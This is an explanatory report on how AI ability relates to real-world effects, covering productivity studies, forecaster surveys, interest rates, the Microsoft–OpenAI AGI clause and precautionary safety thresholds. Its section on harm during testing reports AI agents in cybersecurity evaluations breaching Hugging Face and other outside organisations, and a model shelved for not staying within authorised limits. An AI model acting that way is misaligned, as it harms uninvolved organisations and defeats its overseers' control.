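Reviewing became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The firm withdrew few merged changes, so quality did not visibly collapse, but this check would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet.

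The firm set no limit on spending for its tools, encouraged experiments and had many new projects, so its gain is closer to an upper limit than to an average. With the same tools, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. The older code may have required more local knowledge, but it also used older technology.

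### Whether better models bring bigger effects

Neither study can be used to predict a particular model's effects, but both provide evidence on whether effects grow with ability. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all three generations of tools together. They also report that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. On this evidence, more advanced tools have larger effects, though the later tools, like ChatGPT, were different products as well as better models.

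He and colleagues could not confirm a link between output and particular models. Three leading models came out during their study, and output rose after each. But the researchers found an equally large effect when they tested an imaginary launch in August 2025, a month with no launches. Developers were using AI more every month, so any date in that period would have looked like a turning point.

It is hard to credit a change to one release. A firm's output may rise in the months after it gets GPT-6 Astra because the model is better than earlier ones, staff have had more practice, or managers have changed how teams work. Comparing the months before and after the launch can't separate these explanations.

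### Adoption and profits across the economy

Beyond software, most of the evidence comes from surveys of firms. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms that report using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That is rapid for a business technology, but the survey measures how widely AI has spread and can't show what it changed. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its warehouse around AI.

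In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

The diffusion argument predicts a flat share in the early years, but the flat share is only weak evidence for the argument. The companies judged the effect themselves, with no comparison group. They were asked whether AI had any effect on profit, so the share would not change if the effect doubled at every company that already reported one. Profits are also a poor measure of benefit in a competitive market. If all the firms in an industry use AI to cut their costs and then cut their prices, customers gain and profits stay the same.

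### What forecasters expect ability to lead to

The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in which AI researchers forecast a 69-year gap between machines outperforming people at every task and the full automation of labour. The survey is part of a series. In the latest edition, published in September 2026, the median researcher put machines outperforming people at every task at 2042 and full automation at 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

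Both questions are still about what machines could do, so the new gap of 56 years isn't a forecast of how long diffusion will take either. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large and suggest that the different definitions and questions contribute to it.

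The dates are also less current than the year of publication suggests, because participants answered in December 2024, when the best models were far weaker than Astra. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they publish less than they used to.

One remedy is to combine the two questions, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* did with the previous survey. It found that the median expert gave full automation a 20 per cent chance of being feasible by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103. This summarises the researchers' beliefs better than either date alone, but it is still a forecast of ability.

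A survey of economists addresses effects more directly, because respondents estimated what would happen if AI reached a stated level of ability. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy. In its fastest scenario, AI by 2030 can do years of research in days, produce prize-winning books and music, and act as independently as a chief executive. The economists gave this a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, they expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 61.9 per cent to 59.3 per cent by 2030.

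That is a fall of 2.6 percentage points, or roughly seven million people, and population ageing would cause some of it anyway. The change would be serious, but small compared with the abilities in the scenario. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that under the fastest scenarios, economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. The economists therefore think that ability affects output sooner than employment. They may be wrong, since nobody has observed an economy with such machines, but their answers separate the effect of ability from doubts about whether AI will reach it.

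Ordinary workers and AI developers seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow from it. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar in both groups.

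This evidence suggests that people who came to share the developers' view of AI's ability would also move closer to their view of its effect on employment. But both groups could be wrong about how ability and employment are linked, and Anthropic's staff have reasons to expect a lot of their own product. They may also be generalising from their own work, since many of them write software, where AI has advanced furthest. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff said that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 per cent of the other adults.

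### The case for faster effects

The strongest evidence against slow diffusion is how quickly people have started using AI. Chatbots have more than a billion weekly users, only a few years after most people first heard of them. OpenAI's finance chief says the company's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. By comparison, electric motors took about four decades to power half of American factories.

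These figures show that new technology can reach people quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what people do with it. A person can open a chatbot in a minute, while a hospital that wants to rely on one has to change its records, training and insurance. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was less than 0.1% of American output. That revenue shows that customers value the product at what they pay or more, but they could be gaining far more than that or wasting much of the money.

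Ajeya Cotra disputes the argument's second step, that adoption requires many other changes, and debated it with Narayanan in April 2025 (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Narayanan said that a system can learn to handle unusual cases, but mostly by doing real tasks inside organisations. That takes time, and people may not want it to practise on them. He also thought the consequences of mistakes explained which products worked. A mistake by an AI research assistant produces a flawed report, whereas a shopping agent can spend the customer's money on the wrong thing.

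Cotra replied that a system that was general enough might need much less of this practice. If skills learned in games, code and simulations carry over to other work, ten million practice runs on video games might reduce the examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She suspected that AI was unreliable because it lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples. Once AI matched people in these abilities, its reliability might improve in many fields at once. Employers could then train the system much as they train new staff, instead of waiting for a specialized product.

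This would shorten diffusion considerably, but some delays would remain even for a perfect digital employee. A newly qualified surgeon knows how to operate but still needs a licence, insurance and patients who consent. Cotra agreed that replacing every job would take a long time because the most cautious and heavily regulated sectors would delay it. But she was concerned with where the first extreme consequences would appear, and she pointed out that regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain harmful uses the way they restrain helpful ones.

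In the exchange, Narayanan said what would change his mind. A general assistant that could send emails and book flights reliably enough for people to want it would be "a big shift" if it arrived within a year or two. So would an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, as would a system that learned a practical skill such as driving almost entirely in a laboratory. He would also take notice if AI companies were giving their own systems broad authority over staff and money.

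The evidence since then doesn't settle which of them is right. The task lengths that METR measures have grown very quickly, as one would expect if Cotra is right, but they provide little evidence about whether skill carries over to messier work. The small gain in old code at the company that He and colleagues studied fits Narayanan's emphasis on local knowledge, but their data end in April 2026, before Astra's release. A better test would give the same general system to firms in very different industries and record how much each had to change before the system became useful. If firms had to change less with each generation of models, Cotra's case would be much stronger.

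### Which effects ability predicts, and how soon

How well ability predicts an effect depends largely on how many other people have to act before the effect happens. Individual use can follow within days, since a person only has to open a website. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a clearly better product that is free and easy to use will attract many users, but can't predict how many from benchmark scores.

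In the months after release, a model's ability is a reasonable guide to how much more people will produce on work that resembles the test. In a month-by-month comparison at the company with the doubling target, a developer's output was about 1.5 times its pre-AI level three months after the developer adopted AI, and twice the pre-AI level after nine months. A forecast covering only the first month would have missed most of that gain. A forecast of the same gain at a bank with thirty-year-old software would also have been wrong.

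Predictions become much less reliable once other people have to review, buy or choose the result. A test score is little help in predicting how many products firms will release or how much profit they will make a year later. Changes in employment and national productivity depend on hiring, investment and law, so a single release is a poor basis for forecasting when they will happen, especially when the developer may launch another model within weeks. Forecasting the effects of several years of progress is more reasonable, because firms will be adapting to the whole series of models and the differences between them will matter less.

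Ability at release is more useful for ruling out effects than for predicting them. If a system can't draft a sound contract under favourable test conditions, it won't soon do so unsupervised for paying clients, so a forecaster can rule out the near-term benefits of unsupervised drafting. Harm is harder to rule out, because a law firm might use the system anyway and harm clients through its mistakes.

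## Effects that do not wait for public adoption

Some effects of an AI model come before the public can use it, because its developer has it for weeks or months before anyone else does, and because investors act on what they expect AI to lead to. Other effects require access. A law firm, for example, can't harm its clients with a model it can't yet use. The diffusion argument applies to changes that many firms and households have to make, so it doesn't cover the earlier effects.

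### AI research inside the developer

A developer can use an AI system to build the next one before the system has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this case could be different, because AI systems that kept improving their successors could have sudden effects.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside check would be valuable.

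The company also says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code it adds to its products and systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the bottleneck, as it did at the software firm that He and colleagues studied.

If AI instantly did 26 days' worth of work on a 100-day research project and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74 days, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the work. Anthropic's real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does. But a rise in AI's share of the work from 1 to 26 per cent doesn't mean that research has become even twice as fast.

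OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition: a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a more independent "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

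The intern still needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI's figures measure how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, a researcher might give an agent ten experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, which would increase the amount of work handed to agents without replacing anyone.

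Research can speed up a great deal before it is fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the systems behind the August figure.

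Both companies have a commercial interest in making their systems look useful. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that same weekend of growing dangers. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory, requests that are hard to explain as product promotion.

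Faster research inside a company has no public impact until it leads to later models, which may arrive sooner or be more capable than they otherwise would have been. People outside the company still have to adopt those models, so faster research can make a technology available sooner without speeding up its spread.

### Harm during testing

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to decide who should have access to the model. In 2026, some of these tests harmed organisations that were not involved.

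Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic had set them up incorrectly. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic used only internally, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not announce until June.

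These incidents had consequences well before 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Soon after Astra's release, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

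Anyone who started looking for public effects on the day of Astra's release would have missed all but the last of these incidents. Nobody had deployed these agents, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that businesses have good reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight does not apply. Their distinction between capability and power fits better. To do harm, the agents needed both hacking skill and a route to the outside world, which the testers had left open by mistake. A weaker model would have done less damage with the same access, and properly sealing the test would have prevented the damage altogether.

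### When greater ability means a smaller release

The most capable model may not have the largest public effect, because a developer may give fewer people access to a model that is so capable. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on 17 of 18 benchmarks and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* contrasts this with Meta's Muse Spark, which came out a day later. People could use Muse Spark, though it ranked only fourth on one composite index of ability.

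Anthropic later found a way to offer similar abilities more widely. In June it announced two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* notes that only Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. A test of Mythos 5 therefore may not show what a Fable 5 customer would get from the same request.

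OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users. These limits make little difference to most of Astra's other uses, such as drafting reports or writing ordinary software. Forecasters therefore need to know which abilities a developer has restricted, since a model that is widely available for accounting can be available to very few people for finding security flaws.

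OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That is a failure of control, although greater ability makes such a failure more harmful. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision stopped only one version of the series.

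A model with few users can still affect the public, so the number of users can be a poor guide to the size of its effect. If twenty security teams use a model to find and repair flaws in a common web browser, millions of people who have never heard of the model are safer. If one of those teams leaks the model, the leak may also make millions of people less safe.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

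Financial markets can react to AI before anybody uses it, because the price of a long-term bond depends on what investors expect over the bond's life. The economist Basil Halperin argues that the clearest sign of AGI would be a rise in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If enough people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract the remaining savings. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore conclude in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that either expectation should raise real rates. A jump in rates would show that investors expected something extreme, but not whether it was good or bad.

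The textbook formula is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer to consume now, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, gives Halperin's rule of thumb, which amounts to setting γ at about 1: each extra percentage point of growth adds roughly one point to real rates.

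In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the US 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 per cent. By his rule, if investors became convinced that growth would be three percentage points faster for the next 30 years, the rate would rise to 5.75 per cent. The price of a bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, would then fall from about $44 to $19. Anyone who foresaw this could make a great deal of money by betting against such bonds, and their bets would push rates up.

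The rate in March was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but still within its historical range. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues said that low real rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

A third possibility is that investors think a boom is possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that growth will be ten points faster for 30 years. Investors pay for the average value of the bond, which keeps its value in nine cases out of ten, so its price falls only from $44 to $40. That raises the interest rate by about a third of a point, to 3.1 per cent, whereas averaging the growth rates and applying the rule would add a full point. Rates near 3 per cent are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but weak evidence that they have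 ruled one out. Halperin makes a similarly limited claim. He uses rates to check forecasts of growth above 10 per cent and says that 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect in rates.

### Why the signal is hard to read

Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent when American markets reopened on 8 September, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declared that Astra was AGI. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15 per cent. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good test. Competition might keep AI companies' profits low, for example, and higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today. Real interest rates were three to four percentage points higher than in 2021, but he didn't think Astra had contributed much to the rise.

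AI companies can also raise interest rates by borrowing. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that technology companies raised $250 billion in debt markets in about the first five months of the year, and that analysts blamed AI investment for part of May's jump in long-term rates. This is consistent with Halperin, who expects both demand for loans and lower saving to raise rates. But a rise in rates may therefore reflect the plans of a few large companies rather than a general belief that everyone will soon be richer.

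Other economists doubt that faster growth must raise interest rates by as much as Halperin's rule suggests, or at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on what kind of growth people expect. Someone who expects ten times as much of today's food and clothing has little reason to save, but someone who expects treatments that add twenty healthy years to life has a strong reason to, because future money will buy something that present money can't.

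The theory might also fail because of who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI enriches people who own shares, while those who depend on wages and hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer. They save more, which pushes safe rates down.

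In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from spending on AI that investors expect long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk. Under Halperin's rule, five extra percentage points of growth would raise interest rates by five points, but in Wachter and Wachter's model the safe rate rises by only about half a point. This is because uncertainty gives people a reason to keep saving even when they expect to be richer on average.

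### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested how investors react to major AI model releases by looking at US government bond yields around the release dates. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up. In theory, yields should rise if a release makes people expect faster growth, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell. In an expanded version dated July 2026, they found the same thing but drew a more cautious conclusion.

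| | September 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Typical fall in yields | More than 0.1 percentage points for most bonds | More than 0.1 points for some bonds |
| Implied fall in expected annual growth, per release* | 0.10 points | 0.05 points |
| Or implied fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome | 0.21 points | 0.10 points |
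| Interpretation | Lower expected growth, a smaller chance of catastrophe or abundance, or both | Depends on the economic model, and several models allow higher expected growth |

*With γ set at 2.

The new version makes it harder to maintain what Andrews and Farboodi wrote in an October 2025 article, that investors seemed "unconvinced" that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. It divides the releases by whether Metaculus's median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of release (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). If investors' disappointment explained the fall in yields, yields should have fallen most around the 13 releases where AI did worse than forecasters had expected. Instead, the fall was concentrated around the other 17 releases. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, Andrews and Farboodi found that randomly chosen dates would produce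 so large a movement less than 1 per cent of the time. They found no significant change around the 13 releases where the date moved further away.

Halperin still said in September 2026 that the falling yields would suggest the market had on average been disappointed. That could be right if investors think better AI will leave most people with less to spend, but it is a poor explanation if "disappointed" means the models fell short.

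Yields did not rise around the 13 less impressive releases, which is also puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases brought some good news about AI. On a broader Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around them and 1.3 points around the other 17.

The fall lasted too long to be explained by one day's trading. It began roughly two to three weeks before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models, and lasted about six weeks afterwards. It remained when Andrews and Farboodi left out individual releases and controlled for other economic news, though the result was less certain when they left out two or three releases at once. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the periods they studied overlap. With only 30 releases, a few coincidences could still have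 affected the result.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. Andrews and Farboodi mostly studied closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Since the technology is similar, investors may be reacting to who will profit from it. The dates may also have coincided with other news. Björkegren found no meaningful link with changes in the Metaculus forecast. Andrews and Farboodi later did find a link, in a sample of 30 releases that were all of closed models.

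### Good news that makes government debt safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think Treasury yields could fall because investors expect more growth. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but spends only a little more. They cite official American estimates that if productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion, while required spending on programmes such as pensions would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving the government with more money to repay its debts, so its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower yield.

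They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Their post gives two figures for how much this would lower yields: about 0.7 points in one place and 1.01 in another. Ten-year bond yields fell by only 0.09 points over 15 days around the releases they considered, which on either figure corresponds to about a hundredth of a point of extra annual growth. This is a more believable response to one new chatbot than the changes in growth or extinction risk that Andrews and Farboodi's first model implies.

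But if investors had come to see American debt as safer, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen too. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. They also looked at how much more yield companies pay than the government. If only government debt had become safer, that gap should have widened around the more impressive releases, but it did not. Neither test is decisive, because AI news may also change how risky companies look.

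Another explanation is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain. Some of those savings go into government bonds, which pushes yields down even if everyone expects to be better off. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The bond market therefore provides some evidence that investors take AI seriously, but not yet evidence of whether they expect AI to speed up or slow down economic growth.

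A change in government bond yields affects people who have never used AI, whatever investors' reasons for it. If lower yields reduced mortgage rates from 6.5 to 6.4 per cent, someone taking out a 30-year loan of $400,000 would pay about $26 a month less.

### How many people have to act

The effects in this section happen quickly because they require few people to act. An engineer can give a new model a research task on the day it starts working. One badly configured test can expose another company's systems, and a few executives can cancel a release.

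How long AI takes to have an effect depends less on how many people are involved than on how many have to wait for somebody else. Thousands of investors set bond yields, but each can trade within minutes, without permission from the others. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis needs a supplier to build a product, a regulator to approve it, an insurer to cover it, managers to pay for it and doctors to trust it. If each of those five decisions takes six months and has to wait for the one before, the whole process takes two and a half years.

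Effects that need few people may be no easier to predict. A model's hacking score shows how much damage it could do if it escaped from a test, but not whether an engineer will make a mistake that lets it escape. People have time to watch slow effects develop, but for fast ones they need to assess a system before the developer first connects it to tools and networks, which may be months before its release.

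## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed, and who decides

Even with good measurements, somebody has to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. That decision can move money, trigger safety rules or change what the public believes. There are four main ways to make it.

| Method | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer | Quick, and the developer knows the system best | The developer often gains from the verdict |
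| Verification | A panel of experts | Separates the verdict from the developer | Depends on who sits on the panel and what definition they apply |
| Written trigger | Whoever checks the figure named in a contract or rule | Leaves little to argue about | A system can meet it without having the ability it stands for |
| Precaution | Whoever is responsible for safety | Protects people before anyone is sure | Produces false alarms |

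Between 2019 and 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI tried the first three in their partnership, then stopped making payments depend on a verdict.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through OpenAI's later announcements. Microsoft would earn a return on ordinary AI products, while any system that reached AGI would stay with OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI's Charter already defined AGI using the phrase "most economically valuable work", but Willison points out that a contract needs something more concrete.

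According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, OpenAI had settled by 2023 that its nonprofit's directors would determine when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover the resulting system. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology companies, considered it a safeguard that most directors held no shares. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. He was more worried that Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

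The board kept the decision away from investors, but it had no published test to apply. Its six members included Greg Brockman, who now thinks AGI is here, and Helen Toner, who now calls the term a fuzzy cloud, so the same board might have split over Astra. A board's membership can also change. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

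In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a profit threshold. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this figure as an addition to the Charter's definition. If so, a system would have had to meet both conditions.

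The figure made an early declaration hard to defend, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But profit measures commercial success, not intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. The words "ability to generate" were also open to dispute. If a new system earned $20 billion in its first year, OpenAI could argue that five such years would make $100 billion, so the system already had the ability. Microsoft could reply that competitors might undercut it by the third year.

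OpenAI (2025) announced the next version in October 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, explains that OpenAI alone could previously decide, and that Microsoft reportedly feared it would declare AGI too early on the strength of one impressive model. Several rights depended on the outcome:

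- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other developers, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.

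The panel addressed the fear of an early declaration, and the last of these terms reduced the harm a wrong verdict could do to Microsoft. OpenAI still controlled the timing, because only it could make the declaration that the panel would verify. The announcement did not explain who would choose the panel or what definition it would use. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft jointly confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not give the definition. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 per cent of it, a verdict would have been worth $10 billion a year.

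Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft under which its payments no longer depend on a verdict. They continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though other companies can now have one too. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from the wording that the clause no longer applies.

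The new terms are much easier to apply because accountants can check dates and a cap. But the companies avoided the dispute over the definition of AGI partly by giving up the protection that depended on it. The 2019 arrangement was supposed to keep AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence. The licence announced in 2025 included models built after AGI, and the April announcement listed no exception for them.

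The change also lowered the stakes of declaring AGI. If OpenAI had formally declared it in March 2026, a panel would have had to rule on the claim, and billions of dollars would have depended on its decision. When Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, his statement had no known effect on the contract.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Parties to a contract can wait for a firm answer, but people responsible for preventing harm often have to act before there is one. Aguilera Briones distinguishes standards that have to deliver a verdict from those meant to trigger protection early. An early trigger can reasonably produce false positives that would be unacceptable in a verdict.

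OpenAI used a standard of the second kind for Astra's hacking ability. Its policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

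On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level. It also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, according to its *Path to Astra*. The release began two days later.

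The phrase "cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is success in 50 per cent of a set of simulated attacks, and a model succeeds in 45 per cent, with a margin of error of eight points. Its true rate could be anywhere from 37 to 53 per cent. This result doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, but a tester who needs proof that it is below the threshold would still impose the controls.

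In Astra's case, waiting for the firmer finding would have meant 25 more days of work on a Critical model under weaker controls. That supports the decision to act in August. But one correct warning doesn't show that OpenAI's warnings are well judged, since a company that issued one about every model would eventually be right. Poor testing also makes it harder to rule anything out, so a developer that says it "cannot rule out" a threshold should say what test result would have allowed it to.

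### The costs of being early and of being late

How sure a decision-maker needs to be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose stricter controls on a new model would cost its developer $200 million in delays, and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. The controls are worth their cost if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of $10 billion is $200 million. At 5 per cent, the developer would spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $500 million, although the controls would prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

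The result depends heavily on how well the controls work. If they prevented only a quarter of the harm, the break-even probability would rise to 8 per cent, and a developer who put the danger at 5 per cent would do better to look for stronger controls or use none.

The costs are different for a panel deciding whether AGI has been reached when a yes would end a year's payments of $10 billion from one company to another. A wrong decision either way costs one of the companies $10 billion, so a panel that wants to minimise the expected loss to the wronged company should say yes only if it thinks AGI is more likely than not. If the panel can look again after three months, a wrong no costs only $2.5 billion. It should then say yes only if it thinks the probability of AGI is above 80 per cent, because at 80 per cent the expected loss is $2 billion either way.

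Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has crossed both thresholds can therefore impose the safety controls but refuse to end the payments without contradicting themselves. A single public announcement that "AGI has arrived" can't suit both decisions.

These calculations leave out some effects. Limits on a model's hacking ability also deny that ability to people who would use it to fix security flaws, so delay can cause harm as well as prevent it. False alarms also reduce trust. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 did little harm at the time, but it gave sceptics a reason to discount later warnings. If companies announce AGI with every new model, people may ignore a correct announcement.

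### Whether any event could settle it for everyone

A precautionary threshold works only for people who have agreed to act on it. AI safety researcher and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI will make everyone feel free to say that it is close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes his conclusion that people can either act without general agreement or wait until, "in the best case", it is too late to help much.

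Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students worried more about looking foolish than about being wrong about the fire.

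In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky writes that he can't remember any fire alarm in his life that meant a real fire, and that smoke under a door is better evidence of one. People still leave the building when an alarm sounds, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will lose face by leaving.

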